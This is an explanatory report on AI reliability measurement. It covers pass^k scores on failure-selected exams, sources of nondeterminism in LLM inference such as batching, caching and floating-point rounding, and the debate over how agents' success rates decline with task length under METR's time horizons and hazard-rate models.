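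*FinancialAuditBench* (2026) tested models on auditing tasks. The Chinese models GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3 both succeeded on 29% of single attempts, but over eight attempts GLM-5.2 had a pass^8 of 16% and Kimi K3 had a pass^8 of zero. The hazard rate here is the chance of failing the next attempt after succeeding on all the earlier ones. For GLM-5.2 it was about 28% on the second attempt and 14% on the third, and it was close to zero by the end because the remaining tasks were ones the model could do every time. For Kimi K3 it stayed at around 40% for the few attempts after the first. An auditor could therefore give GLM-5.2 a small set of tasks that it does reliably, but could not find any such tasks for Kimi K3.

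In DeepMind's exam, GPT-6.2 Astra is close to the model with blind spots. If its chance of answering correctly had been 97.8% on every question, its pass^4 would have been 91.5%, well below the actual 97.5%. Its scores imply that it missed about eleven questions every time or almost every time, and that its answers varied noticeably on only two or three others. For Flash-Lite, by contrast, pass@4 and pass^4 are 31 percentage points apart. Averaged over all 18 models, about half of the shortfall in family pass^4 came from questions that a model got wrong all six times, and half from questions on which its answers varied.

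Even consistent failures may be hard to block, however, because a model that fails one question often answers similar ones correctly. Among the top 12 models, between 61% and 85% of the families with any wrong answer had errors on just one of the four questions. Gemini 4 Carbon's family pass^4 was 80.5%, only slightly above the 77.4% it would have had if the questions in a family failed independently. An engineer who blocked everything resembling a failed question would mostly block questions the model answers correctly.

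Different models tended to fail on the same question. In one family of four question variants, 15 of the 18 models missed the same variant, giving 78 wrong answers out of 108, while the other three variants together produced 11. A wrong reference answer could also cause this pattern, although the team had checked that family by hand. A Gemini model graded all the answers. Claude Fable 5.2 reviewed only the answers marked wrong and judged that about 3% of them might be defensible.

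Six right answers out of six are also weak evidence about any one question. By the reasoning used for the billing assistant, they show with 95% confidence only that the chance of failure is below 39%. It takes hundreds of questions to tell an erratic model from one with blind spots.

### Images and extra reasoning

About 73% of the wrong answers were errors of visual perception. The most common were misjudging a position, direction or path (31% of all wrong answers) and miscounting objects (23%). More than half of the counting errors were near misses. Claude Fable 5.2 assigned these causes, and a second model, Gemini 4 Carbon, classified 72% of the wrong answers as visual. The visual share partly reflects the choice of questions, since 58% of them include an image, but the models also did worse on those questions. The top nine models scored 83% to 97% on family pass^4 for text-only questions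 and 64% to 89% for those with an image.

People, by contrast, were most accurate on visual questions (84%) and least accurate on mathematical and symbolic ones (76%) among the candidate seeds. Someone deciding which of a model's answers to check might therefore skip the ones most likely to be wrong.

Most current models can write out intermediate reasoning before they answer, and users can often choose how much. Raising this setting from low to high increased Gemini 4 Carbon's family pass^4 from 55.1% to 97.5% on mathematical and symbolic questions, but only from 66.8% to 69.9% on visual ones. This is probably because reasoning can catch a mistake in a calculation, whereas a model that has misread a picture reasons from the wrong information. The effect on visual questions varied between models. Claude Sonnet 5.5 gained about 20 points and Gemini 4 Hydrogen lost 14, although with only 51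 visual families some of that may be chance.

### What questions selected for failure can show

DeepMind's scores don't measure failure rates in ordinary use, because the selection removed most questions that the models almost always answer correctly, and such questions probably make up much of what people ask chatbots every day. A question that every model on the panel answers correctly 99.9% of the time would have only a 2% chance of producing an error in 20 attempts, so it would almost always be removed. At 97%, it would have a 46% chance of staying in.

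Kelly and colleagues made this choice to exclude tasks on which nearly every model would have scored close to 100%. They acknowledge that the exam covers easy tasks chosen to expose blind spots, not a uniform sample of everyday questions. That makes it closer to fault-finding than to acceptance testing. The launch had the same purpose. It came with a contest offering $50,000 in prizes for tasks that leading models still fail, Rojas (2026) reports in *Google DeepMind launches Humanity's First Exam to test AI reliability*.

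The team defends the scores by pointing out that 16 of the 18 models came out after it had finished collecting questions. Those models' own mistakes did not affect the original choice of questions, though newer models may share weaknesses with older ones. But answers from models in the evaluation did influence the later checks and the choice of one variant to drop from each family. The original selection also counts against the models on the panel. One of them, GPT-5.5, scored 51.7% on family pass^4, so comparing it with GPT-6.2 Astra's 92.4% probably exaggerates how much OpenAI's models improved.

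More attempts would not solve this problem. *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability* (Milletarì and Kundu, 2026) divides the uncertainty in an average score into variation between attempts and variation between tasks. If the 544 questions were a random sample of everyday ones, six attempts at each would give a standard error (the typical sampling error) of about 0.3 points for the erratic model and 0.7 for the one with blind spots. Sixty attempts at each would reduce the first figure to 0.1 but leave the second unchanged, because only new questions can reveal further blind spots. But the sample isn't representative, so the average will also be off by an amount that neither figure includes.

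The gap between pass@4 and pass^4 on the same question is still informative, because choosing difficult questions can increase the number that a model answers inconsistently but can't cause the inconsistency itself. Where the gap is large, as with Flash-Lite, the model can produce the right answer but often doesn't, so one success in a demonstration is weak evidence that the next attempt will succeed.

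The gap between family pass@4 and family pass^4, which DeepMind presents as its main result, is harder to interpret. Kelly and colleagues conclude from the near-perfect family pass@4 scores that a lack of underlying ability is rarely why leading models fail. But a model that misses one variant every time still gets full marks on family pass@4 if it reliably answers any of the other three correctly. Most of GPT-6.2 Astra's family gap of 7.6 points comes from questions that it almost never answered correctly, and the exam provides little evidence that it had the ability to answer them.

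## Why the same request can produce different answers

At a temperature of zero, a model does not pick tokens at random, so the same question should produce the same text every time. Horace He and the AI company Thinking Machines Lab tested this in *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, published in September 2025. They sent the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" to Alibaba's Qwen3-235B model 1,000 times at temperature zero and collected 1,000 tokens each time.

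In one test, 1,000 answers to the same request included 80 different texts, and the most common one appeared only 78 times. All the answers were identical for the first 102 tokens, up to the words "Feynman was born on May 11, 1918, in". At the 103rd token, 992 answers continued with "Queens, New York" and eight with "New York City". Both are true, because Queens is part of New York City. The 992 answers split further at later points.

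### How other users' requests change the arithmetic

The differences begin with rounding. Computers store most of a model's numbers in floating-point form, with a limited number of significant digits, and round the result of each addition. The order of the additions can therefore change the total. In an example from Thinking Machines Lab, (0.1 + 10^20) − 10^20 comes to 0 because the 0.1 disappears when the computer rounds the first sum, while 0.1 + (10^20 − 10^20) comes to 0.1. Language models often run in bfloat16, a 16-bit format that keeps only two or three significant decimal digits.

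The order in which numbers are added depends on how busy the server is. Language models usually run on graphics chips (GPUs), which contain many processors working in parallel, and a server handles several requests together as a batch. *CoRun* (Zhao, Yang et al., 2026) illustrates the effect with two processors that have to add four numbers, a, b, c and d, for each request. If the batch contains one request, the software divides the sum between the processors and calculates (a + b) + (c + d). If it contains four, each processor takes whole requests and adds each request's numbers from left to right, as ((a + b) + c) + d.

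Suppose a chip that keeps three significant digits adds 100, 0.4, 0.4 and 0.4. When a request runs alone, the chip adds the numbers in pairs. The first pair rounds to 100 and the second makes 0.8, so the total is 100.8, which rounds to 101. When the same request runs in a batch of four, the chip adds the numbers one at a time, and the total stays at 100 because each 0.4 is rounded away.

The batch size depends on other users' traffic. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) explains that a prompt submitted repeatedly may share a batch with different requests each time. If the server received the same set of requests again, it would give the same answers, but each user knows only their own request.

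Thinking Machines Lab attributes most of the variation in answers to batch size, the number of requests processed together, rather than to the common explanation that parallel processors finish in an unpredictable order. It repeated one matrix multiplication 1,000 times on a GPU and got identical results. However, in *BlockLock*, Qi, Reviriego and colleagues (2026) ran one prompt alone on an Nvidia H100 chip and still got different texts. The variation stopped when they switched off one of Nvidia's routines for attention, the step in which a model relates tokens to one another.

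These tiny numerical differences matter when two tokens are almost tied. *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?* (Yuan, Li and colleagues, 2025) reports an example in which "know" had a probability of 49.75% and "have" 43.91% in one run. In another run, "have" had 46.65% and "know" 46.64%, so the model chose a different word. In Qi and colleagues' test, a token's score fell from 24.625 to 24.5, the smallest possible change at that size in bfloat16, and another token overtook it.

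Each token affects the ones after it, so one change can redirect everything that follows. In *LLM-42*, Gond, Kamath and colleagues (2026) processed 350 requests one at a time and then repeated them under simulated traffic. The two answers to each request typically matched for hundreds of tokens, but after the first difference, most pairs matched for almost no tokens before differing again.

Hardware and batch size can affect a model's test scores. Yuan and colleagues ran a small reasoning model at temperature zero on AIME 2024, a set of 30 competition mathematics problems, using twelve combinations of chip type, number of chips and batch size. The standard deviation of its accuracy was about 9 percentage points, or nearly three problems, in bfloat16 and zero with 32-bit arithmetic.

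### Cached prompts and 4-bit models

Earlier requests can also affect an answer, even when the server is handling nothing else. Servers often keep intermediate results for text they have already processed and reuse them when a new request begins with the same text. This cache saves agents a lot of time because they resend their growing transcripts at every step. But the server then processes fewer tokens at once than it would without the cache, which can change the order of the additions.

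In *Same Request, Different Answer*, Patodiya (2026) ran 80 agent tasks repeatedly at temperature zero, sending one request at a time so that batching could not affect the results. With the cache off, repeated runs matched in every token for all ten combinations of model, number format and serving software. Between runs with the cache on and off, the text or number of steps for Qwen2.5-7B, a small Alibaba model, differed in 37.4% of tasks with 16-bit weights and 82.5% with 4-bit weights, which are compressed to save memory. These figures are averages over ten random task orders; the original runs, which used a single order, gave 36.2% and 75.0%.

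Near-ties between tokens were about equally common in both formats, but using the cache changed the scores more with 4-bit weights. The gap between the top two scores typically changed by 0.16, compared with 0.028 with 16-bit weights. Patodiya also stored the 4-bit weights in a 16-bit file, which kept their rounded values but made the software use its 16-bit routines. The share of tasks with differing outputs fell to 33.4%. Most of the extra variation therefore comes from the way llama.cpp, the program in this test, calculates with 4-bit weights. Other programs may behave differently.

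When Patodiya restored the cache to a known state, the server repeated its answers exactly. The variation therefore resembles the elusive software faults that Avižienis and colleagues described, which depend on a program's internal state. An engineer who replays a failed request may get a good answer because the cache has changed, and wrongly conclude that the problem is gone.

### The cost of repeatable answers

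Thinking Machines Lab rewrote the routines that add numbers so that the order of addition no longer depends on batch size. With the new routines, all 1,000 answers about Feynman were identical. To measure the slowdown, the company generated 1,000 shorter answers with a smaller Qwen model. This took 26 seconds with the usual software, 55 seconds with the first repeatable version and 42 seconds after the company improved the attention routine.

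vLLM and SGLang, two widely used programs for running language models, now offer modes based on this approach. In SGLang, however, one request that needs a repeatable answer slows down every request in its batch. Gond and colleagues measured a drop from 931 to 415 tokens a second when just one request in eleven needed repeatability. Their own system, LLM-42, generates tokens at full speed, recalculates them in blocks of fixed size and discards any that don't match. It reached 911 tokens a second on the same mix. CoRun, the system that Zhao and colleagues built, processes each prompt separately and then pads the batch with dummy entries so that its size never changes.

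A mode labelled deterministic may give repeatable results only under some conditions. In *Vosti*, Qin, Du and colleagues (2026) tested two settings each of vLLM's and SGLang's deterministic modes while varying the batches, how the software divided prompts, and how it used the cache. With Meta's Llama 3.1 8B, three of the four settings passed every comparison. With Google's Gemma 3 4B, all four gave different token scores in some comparisons of each kind. Qin and colleagues also built a system with a mathematical proof of repeatability under stated assumptions, and it passed all 5,488 of their comparisons. The guarantee applies only to a fixed model and configuration, so it would not hold after an update to the service.

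People who use a company's hosted model usually can't choose a deterministic mode. Anthropic's programming reference page *Method* says results will not be fully deterministic even at a temperature of zero. Some services don't let users set the temperature at all. Google Cloud's *Gemini 3.6 Flash* says the model ignores custom values, and *Wrong and More Confident* (2026) reports that OpenAI's interface returns an error if a user sets a temperature for its reasoning models.

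### Repeatability and correctness

Deliberate sampling and accidental numerical variation need different remedies. An operator can make sampling repeatable by fixing the seed, the number that starts the random-number generator. *The Token Not Taken* (2026) points out that fixing the seed does not remove numerical variation. Removing it requires changes to the arithmetic or to the way the server handles requests. With both remedies, an operator running a model at a temperature of 1 could get different answers by changing the seed and reproduce any of them exactly by reusing its seed.

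Neither remedy corrects a wrong answer, as *Greedy Decoding Is Not Precision-Invariant* (2026) points out. If the shop's refunds actually take seven days, its chatbot is wrong every time at temperature zero but right a quarter of the time at a temperature of 1. *LLM4Trust* (2026) found that lower temperatures made models more consistent but had no clear relationship with their accuracy.

Numerical variation can also make individual answers harder to predict without measurably lowering average accuracy. Patodiya gave the 4-bit Qwen model 500 school mathematics problems, with and without the cache. The text changed in 227 cases, but only 12 answers changed between right and wrong. Nine of those were right only with the cache and three only without it, a difference small enough to be due to chance.

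Temperature zero can also make a test less precise. In the terms used for DeepMind's exam, it turns an erratic model into one with blind spots. Suppose a model's chance of answering a true-or-false question correctly is spread evenly between 0 and 1 across all possible questions. At a temperature of 1, a tester can estimate each question's chance by asking it many times, and the variance between questions is 1/12. At zero, the model is always right on half the questions and always wrong on the rest, so the variance is 1/4 and the tester would need three times as many questions for the same precision. *GYROval* (2026) cites both variances from Miller's warning about tests at temperature zero.

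### When variation is useful

Variation is useful when someone wants several options, such as ten possible names for a café. It also helps when automatic tests can pick out a working program from several attempts. At temperature zero, the model would write the same program every time, apart from the effects of small numerical differences between runs, so if the first attempt failed, the others would too. Voting over several samples also depends on differences between them.

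*Stochastic CHAOS* (Joshi, Aggarwal and colleagues, 2026) argues that deterministic inference hides a model's uncertainty and makes rare dangerous answers easy to miss. A dangerous answer with a probability of 1% has a 63% chance of appearing at least once in 100 independent samples, but might never appear at temperature zero. This is a good reason not to judge a model by a single answer, but a much weaker argument against repeatable arithmetic, because a tester with 100 different seeds could find the dangerous answer and then reproduce it for investigation.

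Joshi and colleagues would rather keep the frequencies of different answers stable, or preserve their meaning and safety, than reproduce each answer bit for bit. Gond and colleagues let the user decide whether each request needs exact repetition. They argue that audits and software tests need it, while creative work often benefits from variety. Letting the user decide seems more practical, since the same service may have to handle both kinds of work.

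### What counts as the failure

By Avižienis and colleagues' definition, a change in the text is a failure only if the service has to reproduce the text, as it does when an auditor needs to replay a decision. Small numerical differences can also matter in training. In one of Thinking Machines Lab's experiments, training collapsed partway through when the software that generated answers and the software that updated the model calculated slightly different probabilities. Training ran smoothly when the probabilities matched exactly, although a statistical correction also prevented the collapse.

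For most other work, it makes more sense to define failure by the properties the text must have. Mandl, Mandl and Häusl (2026), in *LLM Non-Determinism in Deterministic Processes*, call the question of whether two runs produce identical outputs "the wrong starting point". They propose that, before the model starts work, an organisation list the properties that later steps rely on. For a program, these might include its behaviour in tests, its connections to other software and any security problems. Two programs with the same listed properties count as equivalent even if their code differs. A result may then take effect only if it passes a fixed check.

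The billing assistant's definition of a serious failure already takes this form, since it concerns what an answer gets wrong or discloses, regardless of its wording. The formula for the probability of failure on demand also needs no further change, because the oracle could already accept more than one response.

Mandl and colleagues support their proposal with an illustration from regulated software development rather than an experiment. The proposal also has two practical difficulties. First, the check has to come before any irreversible effect, so an agent may redraft a payment instruction any number of times but must not send it until the check is done. Second, the organisation has to know in advance which properties matter. "Queens, New York" and "New York City" are equally good answers to the question of where Feynman was born, unless the answer is needed for a form that asks for the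 borough, which only the first one gives.

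## How agents' success falls as tasks get longer

An agent may take hundreds of steps before there is a result to check, and each step is another chance to go wrong. So an agent should succeed less often on longer tasks, much as a pump is less likely to run for ten years than for one. Since 2025 researchers have argued about the shape of that decline. Most data come from tasks on which agents succeed about half the time, while a company may need a 99% success rate, and extrapolating from one rate to the other requires assuming a curve.

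### METR's time horizon

Most of the data come from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) gave agents 170 tasks, mainly in software engineering. The easiest, such as picking out the shell script from four file names, take a person a few seconds. A 56-minute task is to write a program that converts data from one format to another, and one of the eight-hour tasks is to make a tool for testing stock trades run about 30 times faster. Each agent tried each task about eight times, and a computer scored the results.

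The length of a task is the time a skilled person needs to complete it. METR hired professionals with about five years' experience on average and took the geometric mean of their times on successful attempts. For 21 tasks, it used researchers' estimates instead. Agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete, according to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, so an agent that completes an eight-hour task usually spends much less than eight hours on it.

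For each agent, Kwa and colleagues fitted a curve to the results:

p(t) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

Here p is the chance of success, t is the time a human needs for the task, and β sets how steeply success falls as t grows. When t equals h, the chance is one half, so h is the agent's 50% time horizon. For an 80% chance, (t/h)^β must equal 1/4, so the 80% horizon is h divided by 4^(1/β). Kwa and colleagues found 80% horizons four to six times shorter than 50% ones, which corresponds to a β between 1 and about 0.77. An agent with a 50% horizon of two hours would then have an 80% horizon of 20 to 30 minutes.

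GPT-2, from 2019, had a 50% horizon of two seconds, meaning that it succeeded half the time on tasks that take a person two seconds. The horizon then doubled about every 207 days, reaching 110 minutes with OpenAI's o3 in the spring of 2025. That August, METR estimated that GPT-5 had a 50% horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes and an 80% horizon of 25 minutes. *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025) copies these figures from METR's report.

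Those figures are now out of date, and the later ones are less precise. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, gives about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. The interval is wide because few tasks were long enough to test the model. In March METR (2026) reported that correcting one modelling mistake had lowered recent models' 50% horizons by up to 20%. By May METR was warning on its website that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

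METR updated its time horizon measurements on 20 November 2026, in Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues' *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026). The new version includes much longer and more open-ended tasks, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Faisal's *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (2026), citing the news site The Information, reports that models such as GPT-6 Astra can now finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the horizon doubles roughly every 3.6 months. Models do less well on work that calls for judgement. When METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, its staff considered none of the results useful. A time horizon, like any reliability figure, applies to the mix of demands on which it was measured.

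### Ord's half-life

Kwa and colleagues adapted their curve from psychometric testing, where it relates a person's chance of answering a question correctly to the question's difficulty. They measured a task's difficulty by how long it takes a human. Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposed a curve that, unlike theirs, describes how an attempt goes wrong as it proceeds. It assumes a constant hazard rate, as engineers do for a pump in mid-life. If an agent has the same chance of failing in every minute of human working time, its chance of completing a task of length t is exp(−λt), where λ is the hazard rate. The 50% horizon is then a half-life, so an agent with a 50% chance of completing a one-day task has a 25% chance of completing a two-day task.

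Horizons for other success rates follow directly. Setting exp(−λt) equal to p gives t = −ln(p)/λ, so λ cancels out of the ratio of any two horizons:

80% horizon / 50% horizon = ln(0.8) / ln(0.5) = 0.322

99% horizon / 50% horizon = ln(0.99) / ln(0.5) = 0.0145, or about 1/70

Ord also calculated how long the 99% horizon would take to reach a length that the 50% horizon had just reached. The 99% horizon is 1/70 as long, so it would need about six doublings, which would take about four years at one doubling every seven months. At 3.6 months per doubling, the same calculation gives less than two years.

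METR estimated Claude 3.7 Sonnet's time horizon at 59 minutes for 50% success and 15 minutes for 80%, a ratio of 0.25. Ord considered that close enough to the 0.322 that a constant hazard predicts, given the noise in the data. Across the six agents whose results Ord plotted, the exponential curve fitted about as well as METR's with one adjustable number instead of two, which is a fair argument for starting with the simpler curve. But the typical agent's 50% horizon was four to six times its 80% horizon, a ratio of 0.17 to 0.25, so its 80% horizon was shorter than a constant hazard predicts. GPT-5's ratio was 0.18, with an 80% horizon of 25 minutes instead of the 44 that a constant hazard predicts.

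Human testers also departed from the exponential curve on long tasks. They succeeded about half the time on tasks of an hour and a half. With a constant hazard, they would have succeeded on about 6% of 12-hour tasks, but they succeeded on more than 20%. Ord thought that people might be better at correcting earlier mistakes. He also noted that a group of people with different abilities would produce the same pattern even if each person had a constant hazard. In a footnote, he applied the same reasoning to tasks of different difficulty, an issue that turned out to be the main weakness of the work that followed.

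### A hazard that seems to fall

In January 2026 Gus Hamilton fitted METR's data with the Weibull distribution, which engineers use for parts that wear out or fail early:

S(t) = exp(−(t/s)^k)

S(t) is the chance of surviving to t, and s sets the time scale. The hazard is constant over time if k is 1, rises if k is larger, and falls if k is smaller. Hamilton estimated that k was below 1 for every model, between 0.6 and 0.9 for the leading ones, and about 0.37 for people. Each time the elapsed time doubles, the hazard drops by 24% if k is 0.6 and by 35% if k is 0.37.

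That convinced Ord to give up the assumption of a constant hazard in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* (February 2026). Ord was persuaded because k was significantly below 1 for every model. The better fit alone would not have been decisive, since a curve with an extra parameter always fits at least as well. Newer models had a lower hazard throughout a task, but k had barely changed over the years.

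A falling hazard is good news for long tasks and bad news for short ones. Here are three curves with GPT-5's 50% horizon of 137 minutes, the last two of which also pass through its 80% horizon of 25 minutes:

| Curve | 80% horizon | 99% horizon | Success on an eight-hour task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant hazard | 44 minutes | 2 minutes | 9% |
| Weibull, k = 0.67 | 25 minutes | 14 seconds | 20% |
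| METR's curve, β = 0.81 | 25 minutes | 29 seconds | 26% |

The Weibull curve and METR's give the same time horizons at 50% and 80% success, but their 99% horizons differ by a factor of two. The gap can be much wider when each curve is fitted to all the data, and Ord mentions a Weibull 99% horizon one-twentieth as long as METR's. Hamilton found that the two curves fit about equally well, though METR's fit slightly better. Ord preferred the Weibull because it seemed more plausible before considering the data, but called 99% horizons "deeply uncertain".

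METR doesn't publish 99% horizons because estimating them would require many more tasks, and very short ones, for which it is hard to measure how long humans take. A few broken tasks would also distort the result.

### How easy and hard tasks imitate a falling hazard

Suppose that at every length half the tasks are easy, with a hazard of 0.1 failures an hour, and half are hard, with a hazard of 1. Neither hazard ever changes. The success rate on tasks of length t is the average of two exponential curves:

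S(t) = ½ exp(−0.1t) + ½ exp(−t)

The pooled hazard is the rate at which this average falls, divided by the average itself:

h(t) = (0.1 exp(−0.1t) + exp(−t)) / (exp(−0.1t) + exp(−t))

The pooled hazard starts at 0.55, halfway between the easy and hard hazards. Out of 500 easy and 500 hard attempts, about 452 easy and 184 hard ones are still going after an hour, so 71% of those are easy and the pooled hazard is down to 0.36. After three hours, 370 easy attempts and only 25 hard ones remain, and the pooled hazard is 0.16. It falls because most of the hard attempts have already failed, but an analyst who sees only the pooled results might conclude that agents get steadier as they work.

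METR's tasks do vary in this way. METR reports that on tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Much of the failure near the horizon therefore comes from blind spots, in the sense used for DeepMind's exam. Moss (2026), in *(Updated) METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*, points out that METR's horizons describe a task of typical difficulty for its length. Moss finds that allowing for variation in difficulty moves the 80% horizon by about an order of magnitude, because hard tasks pull the success rate down more than easy ones push it up.

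Ruiqi Zhao's *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (November 2026) showed that if β is 1 or less, a suitable mixture of constant hazards would produce exactly METR's curve. β is 1 or less for every agent whose 80% horizon is at most a quarter of its 50% horizon, which includes the whole range that Kwa and colleagues reported. Such a curve is also compatible with a hazard that rises during every task, provided the tasks differ enough in difficulty. The value of k within tasks can't be lower than β, or than the k of a Weibull fitted to the pooled results, but it can be any amount higher. In one of the paper's simulations, every task had a constant hazard, yet a Weibull fit gave a k of 0.53, lower than Hamilton's figures for the leading models.

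This removes Ord's reason for changing his mind, but it doesn't show that the half-life account is correct. If every model faced the same mixture of easy and hard tasks, we would expect k to be below 1 for all of them.

Even the value of β depends on who fits the curve. METR's two published horizons for GPT-5 imply about 0.81, but Ruiqi Zhao's fit to METR's runs gives 1.11. No mixture of constant hazards can produce a curve with β above 1, and within this family of models only a rising hazard can. Zhao's paper gives no margin of error for the 1.11 estimate.

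### What repeated runs can add

METR ran each agent several times on each task, and the repeated runs provide information that a single success rate leaves out. In the example with easy and hard tasks, the agent succeeds on 63.6% of one-hour tasks. The chance that two runs of the same task both succeed, its pass^2, is the average of exp(−0.2) and exp(−2), or 47.7%. If all one-hour tasks were instead equally difficult, and the hazard fell within each of them exactly as the pooled hazard did, the single-run success rate would still be 63.6%, but pass^2 would be 0.636², or 40.5%. The two explanations therefore give the same success rate for single runs, but values of pass^2 about seven percentage points apart.

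In the mixture, 47.7% is also the success rate of a single run on two-hour tasks. Ruiqi Zhao proves a general version of this. If all tasks share the same k and differ only in difficulty, then

pass^2(t) = S(2^(1/k) · t)

If the hazard is constant, an agent is as likely to succeed twice in a row on a task as to succeed once on a task twice as long. The longer task has to be four times as long if k is 0.5, but only 1.41 times as long if k is 2. An analyst can therefore plot the chances of one success and of two in a row against task length, and find k from the horizontal distance between the curves.

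Ruiqi Zhao applied this to METR's two public sets of runs, which cover 170 and 228 tasks. In the larger set, the distance for the median model was a factor of about 1.6, which suggests a rising hazard. Under many choices of tasks, weights and pairs of runs, no model's 95% interval lay entirely in the range that indicates a falling hazard. An anonymous paper under review, which Zhao cites, independently reached a similar conclusion.

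The evidence for a rising hazard is less solid. In the older set, all five leading models had intervals entirely on the rising side. In the newer set, nine of ten did, but none did when Ruiqi Zhao kept only the tasks METR had timed with people. The method also assumes that repeated runs are independent. Runs METR launched together might have shared a server problem, for example, which would make their results agree too often and the hazard appear to rise. Comparing only runs from different batches removes that particular risk, but in the newer set it left five leading models, of which three had intervals on the rising side.

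Reading k as a description of what happens during a task also assumes that the first hour of a three-hour task is as hard as a whole one-hour task. Repeated runs can't check this assumption, and METR never runs the same task at two lengths. If longer tasks are harder from the first minute, success will fall faster with length and the hazard will seem to rise, even if it is constant during each task.

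### Recording the steps

Ruiqi Zhao tested that assumption by building a task in which every step has a right answer. The model receives a starting number and two lists of coefficients. At each step it multiplies the previous result by one coefficient and adds another. The first 24 steps of a 48-step task are identical to those of a 24-step task, so any difference in accuracy on those steps must come from the rest of the prompt or from the effect of having more steps still to do.

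In the first experiment, Alibaba's Qwen3-8B attempted 100 such chains eight times at 24 steps and eight times at 48. It got the first 24 steps right in 87.1% of runs when the task ended there and in 71.6% when the task continued to step 48, a gap of 15.5 percentage points. Its success rate on those steps was lower in the longer version for 65 chains, higher for 17 and the same for 18. In two more experiments with new chains, the gap was 9.5 to 14 points. OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, tested at 48 and 96 steps, had a gap of 31.5 points.

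For Qwen, the difference appeared late in the shared steps. In one experiment, steps 19 to 24 had a failure rate of 1.8% when the task ended at step 24 and 13.4% when it continued to step 48. Longer lists caused most of this increase. With the number of requested answers held at 24, lengthening the lists lowered accuracy by 11.5 points, though it added only 144 tokens to the prompt. Asking for more answers from the same long lists made little difference. For gpt-oss-20b, the longer lists accounted for about half the effect, and asking for more answers also lowered accuracy noticeably.

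Step-level records can also show how the hazard, the chance of failing at the next step, changes during a run, without any assumption about shorter tasks. If the hazard does not rise, the chance of completing 48 steps without failure is at least the square of the chance of completing 24. In the first experiment, the success rate was 49.5 percentage points below that minimum, so on at least some of the chains the second half was harder to complete than the first. When Ruiqi Zhao gave Qwen the correct 24th value and set steps 25 to 48 as a new task, the error rate returned to roughly that of a short task. An operator could split long jobs in the same way, but only if someone or something can verify the intermediate result.

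Using only the results recorded at the end of each run would have overstated the rise in hazard. From those results, one estimator put k at 7.45 for Qwen in one experiment, compared with 4.2 when it followed the steps within runs. Nobody knows whether METR's longer tasks are also harder from the start, but if they are, that could explain part or all of the rise inferred from METR's data. The experiments used two fairly small models and one kind of arithmetic, with no tools and nothing to explore. Neither a falling nor a rising hazard has been established for METR's tasks.

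### A clock of human minutes

Engineers have a physical reason to measure a pump's hazard rate against its running time, since the bearings turn throughout. An agent's hazard rate is measured against the time a person would take to do the task, and there is no comparable reason why a task's difficulty for an AI should grow in proportion to that time. A falling hazard rate is therefore less meaningful for an agent than it sounds. For example, a Weibull curve with a k of 0.6 has a falling hazard rate when task length is expressed as human time, but a constant one when it is expressed as human time raised to the power 0.6.

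Task difficulty for AI apparently doesn't rise evenly with the time tasks take humans. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, allowed the relationship between the two to take any smooth shape. They found that difficulty was nearly flat between two and 30 minutes and rose steadily elsewhere. Extending an AI's time horizon from three minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than extending it from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases.

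A task's measured length also depends on who is timed. When METR timed people on some of its own programming work, outside contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the staff who maintained the code. If that factor were the same for every task, it would change the half-life but not the shape of the curve. Because it varies, two tasks that take the maintainers equally long can take contractors very different amounts of time.

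### Mistakes that an agent can undo

Survival analysis relies on a failed component, such as a pump, staying failed until somebody repairs it. An agent that writes a faulty line of code, however, may notice when a test fails, correct the line and finish the task. By the definitions of Avižienis and colleagues, that is an error that never became a failure. METR's data record only the final result of each run, not when an unsuccessful run went irretrievably wrong, so the hazard after ten minutes has to be inferred from other tasks.

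The constant hazard doesn't imply that agents are poor at recovering from mistakes, though Ord suggested in 2025 that it was a sign of this. Suppose an agent makes one serious mistake an hour on average and repairs nine out of ten, independently of what went before. Unrepaired mistakes then occur at a constant rate of 0.1 an hour, so the agent's success rate declines exponentially, as it would for an agent that made a tenth as many mistakes and repaired none.

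Transcripts are better evidence about recovery than success curves are. Kwa and colleagues read 31 failed runs by a 2023 version of GPT-4 and 32 by OpenAI's later o1. GPT-4 kept repeating an action that didn't work in 12 of its runs, while o1 did so in two. But o1 gave up too early in 16 runs, compared with eight for GPT-4. The samples are small, and o1's failures came from harder tasks.

Ord's simplest explanation of the half-life also fits METR's tasks poorly. It treats a long task as a series of independent subtasks that must all succeed. But METR excludes work that anyone could split up this way, and regards 1,000 one-hour maths problems as a one-hour task done 1,000 times. Its typical long task is more like debugging a complicated system, where each repair reveals a new problem. What an agent learns in the first hour may make the second easier, or a wrong assumption may spoil the work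 that follows.

Ruiqi Zhao recommends that benchmark designers record whether each run is still correct at fixed checkpoints, and run some tasks at two lengths. Checking correctness is straightforward in a chain of sums, where each intermediate value is either right or wrong. It is harder in a debugging task, because a program that crashes at the checkpoint may be two minutes from working, and one that runs may already contain the mistake that makes the final result wrong. The designers would have to record repairs as well as mistakes, and decide when a run can no longer recover.

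## Combining several models to reduce errors

A long task often fails because one wrong step goes unnoticed and later steps build on it. Engineers usually guard against this with redundancy, giving several components the same job and acting on the majority answer. If three sensors are each right 90% of the time and fail independently, all three are right 72.9% of the time and exactly two are right 24.3% of the time, so the majority is right 97.2% of the time.

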